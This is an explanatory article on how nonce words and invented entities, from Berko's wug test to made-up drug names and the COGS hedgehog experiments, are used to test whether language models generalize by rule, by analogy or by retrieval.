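# Nonce words and invented entities as tests of how language models generalize

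## What are nonce words and invented entities, and why test a model with them?

A nonce word, such as "wug", is made up for a test and has no established meaning. An invented entity is a made-up person, place, disease, drug, scientific paper or other named thing that serves the same purpose. Researchers use both to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model cannot have memorized anything about a word or entity that did not exist until the tester thought of it, so it has to base its answer on something else. The method is much older than language models and comes from the study of how children learn to talk.

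### The wug test

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, asked whether young children have rules for word endings or only remember words they have heard. Testing children on real words can't answer this, because a child who says "witches" may simply remember the word. If a child says that the plural of the invented word "gutch" is "gutches", memory can't be the explanation, because the child has never heard "gutches" before.

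Berko made up words that follow the sound patterns of English and gave each one a picture. The best-known card shows a bird-like animal and then two of them. The experimenter read out "This is a wug", pointed to the second animal, and had the child finish the sentence "There are two". Other cards described a man who "knows how to rick" and did the same thing yesterday, and a man who was zibbing, which meant balancing a ball on his nose. Eighty children took the complete test: 19 preschoolers aged four and five, and 61 first graders between five and a half and seven. Twelve adult college graduates also took it, and Berko scored the children's answers against theirs.

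The children did well on the simple endings. Ninety-one percent said "wugs" and 90% said "zibbing". The more telling results came from pairs in which a real word and a nonce word need the same ending:

| Ending | Real word | Children correct | Nonce word | Children correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural "-es" | glasses | 91% | tasses | 36% |
| Past tense "-ed" after t or d | melted | 73% | motted | 33% |

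If Berko had tested only real words, she would have concluded that nearly all these children had mastered the plural in "-es". In fact, most knew "glasses" as a word but could not extend the ending to a new one. Even their mistakes were regular, as 62% of the children said "one tass, two tass" with conviction. Berko proposed that the children had a simpler rule than adults have: add an "s" or "z" sound to make a plural, but leave the word unchanged if it already ends in a hissing or buzzing sound.

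A nonce word has no dictionary entry, so answers can only be judged against what competent speakers would say, and they don't always agree. For the plural of "heaf", 42% of the adults Berko tested said "heaves", and Berko accepted both that and "heafs". For the past tense of "gling", three quarters of the adults said "glang" or "glung", on the pattern of "sing" and "cling", while almost every child who changed the word said "glinged". Researchers have long disputed whether speakers get such forms from a rule or from similarity to words they know, and the dispute now extends to language models.

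"Wug" is now a poor test item for a model because thousands of articles and textbooks print its plural, "wugs". Finding a replacement that is new to the model takes more care than one might expect.

### Guessing a meaning from the sentence

Berko thanked the psychologist Roger Brown for inspiring the study. A year earlier, Brown (1957) had used a nonce word to study meaning in *Linguistic determinism and the part of speech*. As Lupyan and Yang (2026) describe it in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, children aged three to five saw a picture of a pair of hands kneading confetti in a bowl and heard "sib" in one of several sentence frames. Children who heard "sibbing" took it to mean the kneading. They took "any sib" to mean the confetti and "a sib" to mean the bowl, according to the summary in *How Do Children Learn the Meaning of Words?* by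 I-LABS, a child-development institute at the University of Washington.

The picture was the same each time, so only the grammar around the word could have changed the children's guesses. They had to know already that "-ing" tends to mark an action and that "a" tends to come before something countable. Children seem to take time to learn this. In a later eye-tracking experiment, *Studying the Real-Time Interpretation of Novel Noun and Verb Meanings*, three- and four-year-olds looked more at a video of a new action when they heard "She is dasing" than when they heard "A dase". Children aged 20 months showed no significant difference.

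Nobody had decided what a sib was, so a good answer from the children was the guess that the sentence best supported.

### How a language model learns

A language model is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A program called a tokenizer splits this text into subword pieces. A common word is usually one piece, while a rare or new word is split into several, so "wugs" might become "w", "ug" and "s". The model represents each piece by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. It uses the embeddings of all the pieces so far to compute a probability for every piece that could come next.

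Training consists of making those predictions better. For a text made of the pieces x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the training procedure lowers the sum

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If the model gave that piece a high probability, the term is close to zero. If it gave a low one, the term is large, and the procedure adjusts the embeddings and the model's other internal numbers to do better next time. Over trillions of pieces this yields a system that can continue almost any text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

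A model can lower that sum by memorizing facts or by learning patterns. For example, it can store the whole word "witches", learn that words ending in "-ch" take "-es", or do both. Its answer to "What is the plural of witch?" will be the same in each case, so a correct answer on an ordinary test doesn't show whether the model memorized it or applied a pattern. Exam questions have the same problem, since the exam and its answer key may have been in the pretraining corpus.

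*Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) tested whether a model that read text letter by letter had learned which suffixes attach to which kinds of word, for instance that "-ion" goes on verbs. Testing it with "edit" and "-ion" would prove little, because the model had probably seen "edition" many times. To get bases it had not seen, the researchers had the model generate text, picked out nonexistent words, and measured the probability it assigned to each suffix after them.

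In one respect, a new word is less new to a model than it was to the children in Berko's study. Even if the model has never seen the whole word, it has an embedding for each of the word's pieces, shaped by all the real words that contain that piece, and it can use these embeddings to process the new word.

### Three sources of an answer

A model can produce the content of an answer in three ways. *Form-based generalization* is treating a new item correctly because of its spelling, sound, ending or place in a sentence, as the children did with "wugs" and "sibbing". *Retrieval* is answering from a fact or phrase stored during training. *Confabulation*, which many papers call hallucination, is stating specific "facts" about something on which the model has no information. A model can also respond with *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that the thing is unknown or does not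 exist.

Suppose a tester makes up a drug name, "dravopril", and asks a model for the word's plural, the drug's likely use, and the year US regulators approved it.

The plural is easy. "Dravoprils" follows from the shape of the word, and the model needs no information about any drug to produce it.

A model can infer dravopril's likely use from its name. Naming authorities reserve the ending "-pril" for ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, and a model that has read about captopril, ramipril and lisinopril can learn what they share. "Probably high blood pressure" is then a good answer. It combines what the model has stored about real drugs with the ending of the new name. This still counts as form-based generalization, because the model had stored nothing about dravopril itself.

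Dravopril does not exist, and the ending of a drug's name does not encode its year of approval, so any year the model gives is a confabulation. A model could easily give one, because the most likely continuation of "regulators approved dravopril in" is a year, as it would be for any drug. The model might give the year for a real drug with a similar name, such as 1987, when lisinopril was approved. In that case, it has recalled a true date but attached it to the wrong drug.

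If the tester had asked about lisinopril, a model could have retrieved all three answers, and a perfect score would not have shown whether it could do more than retrieve. The model can't retrieve answers about the invented name, so the tester can distinguish a sound inference from a made-up fact. The wording alone doesn't reveal the difference, because a model can write "dravoprils", "high blood pressure" and "1987" in the same fluent and confident sentence.

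The children in Berko's study also sometimes used a word they already knew instead of forming a new one. Berko showed children and adults a picture of a man with a ball on his nose and asked what they would call a man whose job is to zib. Every adult said "zibber", but only 11% of the children did. Another 35% of the children gave no answer, and many of the rest named a real occupation, such as clown or acrobat.

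### The main designs

Researchers have built several kinds of test on this idea, and they differ in what they count as a good answer.

| Design | Example | A good answer | Is guessing right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflect a new word | One wug, two … | The form that speakers of the language would give | Yes |
| Interpret a new word in context | A sentence or passage containing "sib" | The meaning that the context best supports | Yes, as far as the context goes |
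| Reason with invented names | A logic puzzle about made-up people or places | The conclusion that follows from the prompt, the same as with real names | No need: the prompt holds everything |
| Train on invented facts | Texts about a made-up person, then questions about that person | The fact from the texts, even when the question uses new wording | No: the model should retrieve |
| Ask about things that do not exist | "What is the standard dose of dravopril?" | Abstention | No |
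| Plant invented facts as tracers | A made-up statement hidden in a document, then a question about it | An accurate report of what the model knows; knowing the statement is evidence that the document was in the training data | No: a lucky guess is a false alarm |

The first two designs require the model to guess, and researchers often tell it so. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Morphology Matters*, gave a version of Berko's test in six languages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that the nonce word was a word in the language being tested. Native speakers accepted 74% of GPT-4's answers and 64% of GPT-3.5's, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Lupyan and Yang replaced nearly all the content words in whole passages with nonsense and asked recent models to translate the result into normal English. They told the models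 to be specific, and not to give up and write "something" or "someone".

In a test about nonexistent things, that same willingness is the fault the tester is looking for. Berko remarked that a child whose English was only a store of memorized words might refuse to answer because they had never heard of a wug. That refusal would have counted as a failure in the wug test, but it is the right response when a model is asked "What year did regulators approve dravopril?" A model that always guessed could do very well on the first two designs but would fail the fifth completely, and one that always abstained would do the reverse. Users need a model that can tell the two situations apart, and neither score alone would show whether it can.

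Often only the wording of a question shows whether it calls for an inference or rests on a false premise. "What would a drug called dravopril probably treat?" can be answered from the name, because the ending "-pril" suggests a blood pressure drug. "What dose of dravopril should my father take?" presupposes that the drug exists, and a helpful answer has to challenge that first.

Even within one test design, a model can score highly without generalizing. GPT-4 did best in Vietnamese, where native speakers accepted 91% of its answers, compared with 62% in German. But Vietnamese words don't change their form for number or tense, so a model that merely repeated the nonce word would often be right. Berko's children also repeated "tass" unchanged, which is wrong in English and was their most common error. The Vietnamese score is therefore weaker evidence of generalization than the German one.

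Models can also rely on retrieval when the invented words sit inside familiar text. In Lupyan and Yang's experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the translations scored an average of 0.59 for closeness in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, but a passage from *Great Expectations* scored 0.99. The novel was certainly in the model's training data, and the surviving grammar and punctuation were apparently enough to identify it despite the unfamiliar nonsense words. However, the model also recovered much of the meaning of unpublished student essays, so it did not need the original to do well.

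In the first three designs, the tester wants to rule out retrieval. When researchers train a model on invented facts, they want to measure retrieval, and the invention guarantees that the model learned the facts only from their texts. A planted fact, an invented statement that someone puts into a document as a tracer, works the same way, except that the tester doesn't know whether the developer trained on the document. The statement therefore has to be hard to guess. If the document says that an imaginary town lies on a river, a model that never read it may well say the same, because most towns do. If it says that the town's clock has run eleven minutes slow since 1911, a correct answer is very unlikely to be luck.

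## How can a tester make a word that a model has never met?

A tester needs a string that could be an English word but appears nowhere in the model's training data. Typing letters at random would almost certainly produce an unseen string, but one like "dzgls" looks nothing like English. A model that handles it badly may still handle new English-looking words well. The two requirements conflict because the more a string resembles real words, the more likely it is that someone has already used it or that the model will mistake it for a word it knows.

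### Building a plausible string

Psychologists often use nonce words in experiments where people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. New, Bourgin and colleagues (2023), in *UniPseudo*, point out that if all the false words consist of consonants, people will look for a vowel instead of reading the string. So the false words have to follow the spelling habits of the language. In English, for example, a false word can contain "qu", as many real words do, but not "qr", which appears in none.

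A tester also has to check an item's neighbours, the real words that differ from it by one letter. "Cleam" is a neighbour of "clean", and anyone who reads "addomen" will think of "abdomen". People's reaction times to such items depend on how common the original word is. A language model might treat "addomen" as a typing error and answer from what it learned about abdomens. The test would then measure retrieval, which the tester wanted to rule out.

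Several tools automate the work. Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart built the ARC Nonword Database (*358,534 Nonwords*) by modelling which sounds and spellings can follow one another in one-syllable English words. Of these nonwords, 48,534 sound exactly like real words, as "nale" does, and a tester will usually want to filter them out. Keuleers and Brysbaert's program *Wuggy* (2010) handles longer words and several languages. It starts from a real word, splits its syllables into smaller parts, and swaps in about equally common parts from other words.

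UniPseudo works from a list of real words that the user supplies, preferably at least 100 of them. Suppose the list contains six-letter English nouns. The program cuts each noun into four overlapping chunks of three letters and records where each chunk stood, so "wisdom" gives "wis", "isd", "sdo" and "dom". It then builds a new word from left to right:

1. It draws an opening chunk at random, favouring common ones: "gra", as in "gravel".
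2. It draws a second-position chunk that begins with "ra": "rad", as in "trader".
3. It draws a third-position chunk that begins with "ad": "ado", as in "meadow".
4. It draws a final chunk that begins with "do": "dom", as in "wisdom".

The result is "gradom", which is among the examples that New and colleagues print. The probability of getting it is

P(gradom) = P₁(gra) × P₂(rad | ra) × P₃(ado | ad) × P₄(dom | do),

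where P₂(rad | ra), for instance, is the share of "rad" among all the second-position chunks that begin with "ra". Any three letters in a row occur at the same place in some real noun, so the output nearly always looks like English.

A generated word is sometimes a real English word. New and colleagues give 40 English examples in their paper, including "yelped", "railed" and "ruddle", a red pigment for marking sheep. They advise users to generate about three times as many items as they need and pick the best by hand.

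They also compared 100 eight-letter French items from each of several tools. Thirty-two of UniPseudo's items were one letter away from a real word, compared with six of Wuggy's. They count this in favour of UniPseudo because real words also have many such neighbours, and they are probably right for experiments on human reading. For testing a language model, it is more of a drawback, because the model might retrieve the neighbouring real word instead.

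### Checking that nobody has used it

"Gradom" looks like a possible English word and isn't in an English dictionary, but it is an everyday form of "grad", the Croatian word for "city". It therefore appears many times in the training text of a model trained on web pages in dozens of languages. The tester has to search the training text itself, not just check a dictionary.

If the training corpus is open, it is practical to check that a word never appears in it. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index for exact searches of very large text collections. The index is essentially a sorted list of every position in the text, which lets a program quickly find any sequence or establish that it never occurs. A single server can build the index for 1.4 trillion subword pieces in about two days, using 10 terabytes of disk.

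A count of zero doesn't prove that a word is absent from the training data. An exact search for "gradom" can miss "Gradom", "gradoms", or "gra-dom" split across two lines in a scanned text. Testers can't search the training data of the leading commercial models, because the developers don't publish it. They can use a web search engine instead, but it covers pages that are online today, while a developer may have used deleted pages, licensed books or text generated by another model.

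A made-up word can also stop being new. A string that is unused this year may be a product name next year, and researchers spoil their own items by publishing them, as happened with "wug" and with "blicket", a made-up noun from studies of how children work out cause and effect. It is safest to generate new items for every experiment, record the date, and keep the list private until testing is over.

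### A new string made of old pieces

Even a string that passes every search is only new as a whole, because the model knows its subword pieces from other words.

*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) gives two examples from a set of Italian nonce words. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta". "Etta" is a real Italian ending that means "little", which hints that a mesetta is something small. The tokenizer splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which would help an Italian reader. A tester who uses both words in one experiment unintentionally gives the model a clue about one of them.

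Such clues can reverse a word's meaning. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) attached 80 prefixes and suffixes, half of them negative, to 11 nonce words such as "roagly". A reader can guess that "unroagly" means the opposite of "roagly" without knowing what "roagly" means. The paper also tested 330 real words whose first or last piece only looks like a negative affix, and the model Flan-T5 judged 96% of them correctly. This suggests that a model can weigh all of a word's pieces together without being misled by one of them, although Flan-T5 may have already known these words.

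Smaller groups of letters may carry associations too. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) mentions "slip", "slide" and "slope", which all involve sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip". If such patterns shape a model's embeddings, a made-up verb that begins with "gr-" already has an association with holding things.

Overall, *Pseudowords as probes* found that large language models show little of the sensitivity to word parts that governs how people process made-up words. So a tester shouldn't assume that a model guesses from "-etta" just because an Italian would.

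Whether leakage is a problem depends on the test. In a wug test, using the word's ending is the skill being tested, but in a logic puzzle about made-up animals, a name that sounds like a bird's is an unwanted clue. The simplest remedy is to use many strings and reassign them at random, so that "gradom" is a bird in one puzzle and a stone in the next, and the associations roughly cancel out.

### Starting from a blank embedding

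A tester with access to the model's weights can avoid splitting the new word into pieces by adding it to the vocabulary as a single entry with its own embedding. The tokenizer then treats the word as one unit, so the model cannot see its spelling and has not met it in training.

*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) used this method to imitate a child hearing a new verb. The study added "pilked" to a model as a random list of numbers, then trained the model on a sentence containing the verb, changing only those numbers. All the model's information about "pilked" therefore came from the chosen sentence. If that sentence had the form "She pilked me the ball", the study could then measure the probability the model assigned to sentences of the form "She pilked the ball to me".

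This method needs access that outsiders rarely have to commercial models, which accept only text. A more fundamental problem is that a random embedding may be unlike anything a pretrained model has learned to handle, because the model has only worked with embeddings shaped by its training. The best-known experiment with new embeddings had this problem, and researchers still disagree about what it showed.

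### The hedgehog problem

The experiment builds on *COGS*, a test from Kim and Linzen (2020). A model receives an English sentence and must write its meaning in logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output lists a hedgehog, a cake and an act of eating, and marks who ate what. The training set has 24,155 examples. Only one of them contains "hedgehog", as the subject. The test set includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object.

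A person who understands one of these sentences will understand the other, because people know how nouns work in general. Linguists call this compositional generalization, which means working out the meaning of a new combination from familiar parts. COGS covers 21 kinds of difference between training and test sentences, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Eighteen of them, which Kim and Linzen call lexical, use a known word in a new way. The other three need a sentence structure that the training set doesn't contain.

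Kim and Linzen first tested models trained only on COGS. These got 96–99% right on familiar kinds of sentences but only 16–35% on the gaps. Pretraining seemed to solve most of this problem. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that T5-base, a version of an open model Google released in 2019, got about 83% right on the gaps.

But T5 had already been trained on about a trillion subword pieces from C4, a web corpus. Although the COGS training set withheld "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, C4 did not exclude sentences about people liking, feeding or photographing hedgehogs. T5 might have been using what it had learned from such sentences.

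In 2022 Kim and Linzen, now with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, replaced "hedgehog" and the other key words with items that T5 could not have met. In one experiment they used strings of letters, either fully random ("dvalcxw") or alternating between consonants and vowels ("bahufowu"), and checked that none occurred in C4. In another they gave each word a new embedding, which started as random numbers, the average of all existing embeddings plus a little noise, or the embedding of a vocabulary slot that T5's training had never used. They then trained T5-base on the altered COGS, with five runs for each version.

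They also added a control called Test-Lex, with 12,000 sentences in which the new word keeps the role it had in training. A model that fails Test-Lex has trouble with the word itself. A model that passes Test-Lex but fails the main test has trouble moving the word to a new role.

| Form of the key words | All 21 cases | Lexical cases only | Test-Lex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
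| New strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| Fresh embeddings, random | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| Fresh embeddings, average | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| Fresh embeddings, unused slots | 6% | 7% | 40% |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well pretrained models generalize. The overestimate was 14 to 19 percentage points when measured with novel strings, and about 51 points even with the best of the new embeddings.

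The Test-Lex column changes the interpretation of the result for strings. With strings such as "bahufowu", T5 got 74% right in new roles and 70% in old ones, so moving the word to a new role did not lower its accuracy. The whole loss came from handling a strange word at all, perhaps because T5 had to copy the string piece by piece into its answer. Knowing "hedgehog" from the web had evidently helped T5 about equally in both roles.

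With random fresh embeddings, moving the word to new roles did lower T5's accuracy, from 79% to 37%. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky checked some simple explanations. T5 had learned all the training sentences with the new words perfectly. About 97% of its answers in the lexical cases contained at least one new word, so it could produce the words but often used them in wrong answers.

### More pretraining, worse results?

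If fresh embeddings expose a weakness that comes from pretraining, a model with less pretraining should do better. To test this, the three researchers pretrained copies of T5-small, a smaller version of T5, on different amounts of Wikipedia. They gave every copy random fresh embeddings and also tested the original T5-small, which Google had trained on C4.

| Pretraining, in subword pieces | All 21 cases | Lexical cases only | Test-Lex |
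|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| 1 million | 68% | 79% | 83% |
| 5 million | 60% | 70% | 73% |
| 25 million | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| 50 million | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 100 million | 79% | 92% | 94% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 84% | 88% |
| 1 trillion (original T5-small) | 28% | 33% | 80% |

The first and last rows show that a model with no pretraining beat the fully trained one by 47 points. In between, scores fall up to 50 million pieces, then jump to their highest point at 100 million. Overall, more pretraining correlates only weakly with lower scores (−0.29, p = .07).

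The gap between Test-Lex and the lexical cases, which isolates the difficulty of a new role, is below nine points in every row except the last, where it is 48. The evidence that pretraining damages this ability therefore comes mostly from one model, which differs from the others in its corpus as well as in its amount of training. The damage may well be real, but the table can't show where between a billion and a trillion pieces it begins, or whether the amount of text causes it.

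### Inflated scores or an unfair handicap?

These experiments may show either that exposure to the real words had inflated the earlier scores, or that the replacements put pretrained models at a disadvantage that has little to do with grammar.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the string experiment on two other datasets: GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography, and SCAN, a set of commands like "turn left after jump twice". When the researchers swapped in made-up strings, the pretrained models' scores dropped sharply. Models trained from scratch did about as well as before, as one would expect, since "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" are equally new to a model without pretraining.

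This confirms that familiarity with the words raises scores, so a test that uses real words can't establish how well a pretrained model generalizes. It's still unclear how much of the advantage concerns grammar, because a pretrained model could also lose points just by handling odd strings badly. Sun and colleagues also found that the choice of words can change which model looks best. They compared how the original and altered tests ranked six types of model, using a correlation where 1 means the same order. The values ran from 0.23 to 0.69, whereas repeated runs of an unaltered test had an average correlation of 0.76.

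Some of the benefit of pretraining seems to be general, rather than the result of exposure to the test words. Orhan found that models pretrained only on non-English text or only on computer code also did significantly better on COGS and SCAN than models trained from scratch. These models would have seen few English sentences about hedgehogs, although code does contain English comments.

For fresh embeddings, the handicap is the better explanation of the very low scores. T5-base got 32% with one way of choosing the starting numbers and 6% with another, even though its knowledge of English grammar was the same in both cases. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) helps explain the 6% by pointing out that new words are identical at first if they all start from the average embedding. The noise in the 2022 experiment would have separated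 them a little, but T5 still had very few examples from which to learn to distinguish 21 near-copies.

One way to make a better embedding is the method in *Token Distillation* (2025), which adjusts the new embedding until the model's internal activity matches what it would be if the word were still split into its old pieces. This should remove much of the handicap, but it also brings back the associations of those pieces, which the tester had added a new embedding to avoid. If a pretrained model can readily use an embedding, that seems to be because the embedding draws on words the model already knows.

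Kim, Linzen and Smolensky reasonably reply that if a model applied a general rule to nouns, then once it had learned a noun from its training sentence, it shouldn't matter which numbers represent that noun. The choice of numbers made a very large difference for T5, so T5 was not applying such a rule. I think that conclusion holds, even though 32% does not estimate how T5 would treat a new word in ordinary text.

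Strings are better for that purpose, and they are the only option with a commercial model that accepts only text. The exact figures are out of date, since T5-base is far smaller than current models.

### What can a test fairly demand?

A related dispute is over what we can reasonably expect of any model on COGS. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trace it to a 2019 definition by Geiger and colleagues. Roughly, a test is fair if the training set pairs every operation with every type of input it is paired with in the test.

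The hedgehog sentences meet this standard. The training set contains many simple noun phrases as objects, and "the hedgehog" is another. One of the structural cases does not meet it, because phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, and the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". Jabbar and colleagues argued in 2025 that this task is not well posed. They also showed that a lexical task gets harder if the test word appears in different surroundings from other words of its class. Their objection to the structural task doesn't apply to T5's trouble with fresh embeddings, which appears in the lexical cases, where the test is fair.

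Moisio and colleagues think the definition is too strict, because people can do the supposedly unfair task. Kim and Smolensky taught adults an artificial language in which modifiers occurred in only one position, and the learners tended to use them in other positions too.

Moisio and colleagues attribute the models' failures to a lack of variety in the training data. When the COGS training set also included phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects, accuracy on the cake sentences rose from 0% to 32%. When those phrases occurred only as subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. The training data apparently had to show different kinds of noun phrase in the same positions. Adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference.

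SCAN's training set leaves the verb "jump" out of longer commands, and small models trained on it usually fail when "jump" appears in one. Patel and colleagues found in 2022 that such models could handle "jump" once the training set contained more verbs. A model can therefore fail with a new word because it has seen too few similar words, even when its design allows the generalization.

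## Do models inflect new words by rule or by likeness to known words?

Someone who says that a man "zibbed" yesterday may have applied the rule of adding "-ed" to make a past tense. Or they may have noticed that "zib" resembles "fib" and "rib", whose past tenses are "fibbed" and "ribbed". Both methods produce "zibbed", so the answer doesn't show which one the speaker used. Psychologists and linguists have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly over the English past tense.

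### The past-tense debate

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small neural network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Without being given a rule, the network adjusted its connection strengths to fit the examples, and it then produced correct past tenses for many verbs it had not seen. They concluded that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing one.

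Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique that pointed to, among other things, bizarre outputs such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". In the theory that grew out of their critique, speakers have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb and a memory that supplies exceptions such as "sang". Memory works partly by resemblance, which would explain why most of the adults in Berko's study said "glang" or "glung" for "gling".

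In 2003, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had English speakers rate past tenses of nonce verbs and found that adding "-ed" sounded better for some verbs than for others. For example, English verbs that end in an "f", "s" or "sh" sound are all regular, and speakers rated "-ed" especially highly on new verbs with those endings. A single general rule would not predict this difference. Albright and Hayes proposed many narrower rules, each with its own reliability, and a program that learned such rules fitted the ratings better than one that worked by analogy.

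They also distinguished the two accounts more precisely. A rule applies to all words that share a property, such as a final sound, and ignores everything else about them. An analogy can use any resemblance, so "gling" might resemble "cling" in its ending and "glide" in its beginning.

The plural "wugs" doesn't show whether a model inflects by rule or by likeness to known words. The rule "add -s" produces it, and so does a comparison with "bug", "mug" and "rug". Testers need words for which the two accounts predict different forms.

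### Made-up adjectives and their nouns

English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness", and the choice is sometimes hard to predict. Adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness", but those in "-ive" can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "aggressiveness". Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, used this variation to test GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They chose GPT-J because its training corpus, the Pile, is public, which let them check that their test words were new to it and train simpler models on the same vocabulary for comparison.

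The researchers used UniPseudo, the generator that produced "gradom", to make 50 nonce adjectives for each of four endings. Neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occur in the Pile. They measured the probabilities GPT-J assigned to pairs of nouns such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness" after a prompt such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun", and counted the more probable noun as the model's choice. They averaged the results over 12 prompts.

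They then compared GPT-J's choices with those of two models from cognitive science, one built on rules and one on analogy.

Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner builds rules by comparing pairs of words. From "sensitive/sensitivity" and "relative/relativity", it can derive the rule that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity". It keeps merging rules in this way to get more general ones. It scores each rule by how often the rule gives the right answer among the words it covers, and the score can also take into account how many words support the rule. For a new adjective, it uses the best-scoring rule that applies.

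The Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, has no rules. It stores every example and adds up how similar the new word is to each of them. In a standard form, the support for "-ness" on a new adjective x is

S(-ness) = Σ n_y × exp(−c × d(x, y)),

where the sum runs over all stored adjectives y that have a noun in "-ness". The distance d(x, y) is larger the less alike the two words are, and c sets how quickly a stored word loses influence with distance. The model computes the same sum for "-ity" and picks the ending with more support.

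The weight n_y depends on whether the model counts types or tokens. Type frequency is the number of different words that show a pattern, so in a model based on types, every word has a weight of 1. Token frequency is the total number of times those words occur, so in a model based on tokens, a noun that occurs 1,000 times has a weight of 1,000. Hofmann and colleagues ran both versions of both models, and the table shows how often each agreed with GPT-J.

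| Ending | Nonce example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings don't distinguish the four versions, because all four always choose "-ity" after "-able" and "-ness" after "-ish". On the variable endings, the analogical model that counts tokens agrees with GPT-J most often.

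The models choose different nouns for "pepulative". The rule learner has a reliable rule that adjectives in "-tive" take "-ity", so it chooses "pepulativity". The analogical model compares the word with similar ones. Among adjectives in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so the version that counts types also chooses "-ity". But "manipulative", a close neighbour, has two nouns in the Pile, with 1,544 occurrences of "manipulativeness" and 26 of "manipulativity". In the version that counts tokens, this neighbour therefore gives "-ness" 59 times as much support as "-ity". Together with other frequent neighbours, it leads that version to choose "pepulativeness", as GPT-J does.

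The margins in the table are small, though. For "-ous", the analogical model's lead over the better rule learner is 4.6 percentage points, or two to three words out of 50. For "-ive", it is about one word, and the difference from the rule learner that counts tokens is not statistically significant. Random guessing would match GPT-J half the time, so even the best model leaves much of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained. The result is good evidence against this rule learner as a full account of GPT-J, but weaker evidence that GPT-J works like this analogical model.

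### Could regular endings still follow a rule?

GPT-J might use analogy for "-ive" and a rule for "-ish", much as people use both in Pinker and Prince's theory. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words. They reasoned that if the model forms "selfishness" by rule each time, it doesn't need to store the word, so the word's frequency in training shouldn't matter.

They took nouns for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible forms and measured GPT-J's confidence as

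log p(form in the Pile) − log p(form not in the Pile).

Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J was more confident about nouns in "-ity" and "-ness" that occur over 100 times than about those that occur ten times or fewer. This held with every prompt and for all ten adjective endings they examined, including very regular ones such as "-less" and "-ish". The effect was larger for endings where "-ity" and "-ness" compete more. They conclude that GPT-J stores even regular nouns and that no ending follows a rule.

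The first part of that conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow as easily. A model could store "selfishness" and still apply a rule to "friquish". It would then still be more confident about frequent words, because memory and the rule would support the same answer. The experiment counts against theories in which speakers or models never store regular forms. It can't show what happens with a word that has no stored form, which is what a nonce word tests.

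Two mistakes give more direct evidence. With one of the prompts, GPT-J chose "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although the Pile contains no nouns ending in "-ishity". A strict rule for "-ish" would never produce these forms. Something in the first part of the word apparently influenced the choice, as one would expect of a system that uses any resemblance it finds.

### Do people and models count differently?

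Earlier research suggests that people generalize over types, meaning that they extend a pattern to new words when it occurs in many different words, and that a single very common word has little influence. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J with 22 native speakers, who chose between the two nouns for each nonce adjective. Each adjective received 11 human answers. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same choices.

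The analogical model that counts types agreed best with the speakers' majority choice, matching it on 76% of the "-ive" words and 64% of the "-ous" words. The version that counts tokens agreed on 70% and 52%, GPT-J on 63% and 50%, and GPT-4 on 44% and 40%. The researchers argue that both language models give frequent words too much weight, GPT-4 if anything more so than GPT-J.

On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the speakers reached 0.90 for words ending in "-ish" but only 0.10 for "-ive" and 0.05 for "-ous". All 11 chose "rebelorousness", but for many other words a different set of 11 people could easily have produced a different majority. GPT-4 matched the majority on 20 of 50 words (40%), but with majorities this unstable, that score is weak evidence of how human its choices are. Type counts don't fully explain the speakers' choices either. The Pile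 has more "-ness" types than "-ity" types after "-ous" (2,450 against 1,372), yet the speakers leaned slightly towards "-ity". Hofmann and colleagues suggest that some people may treat "-osity" as a single ending.

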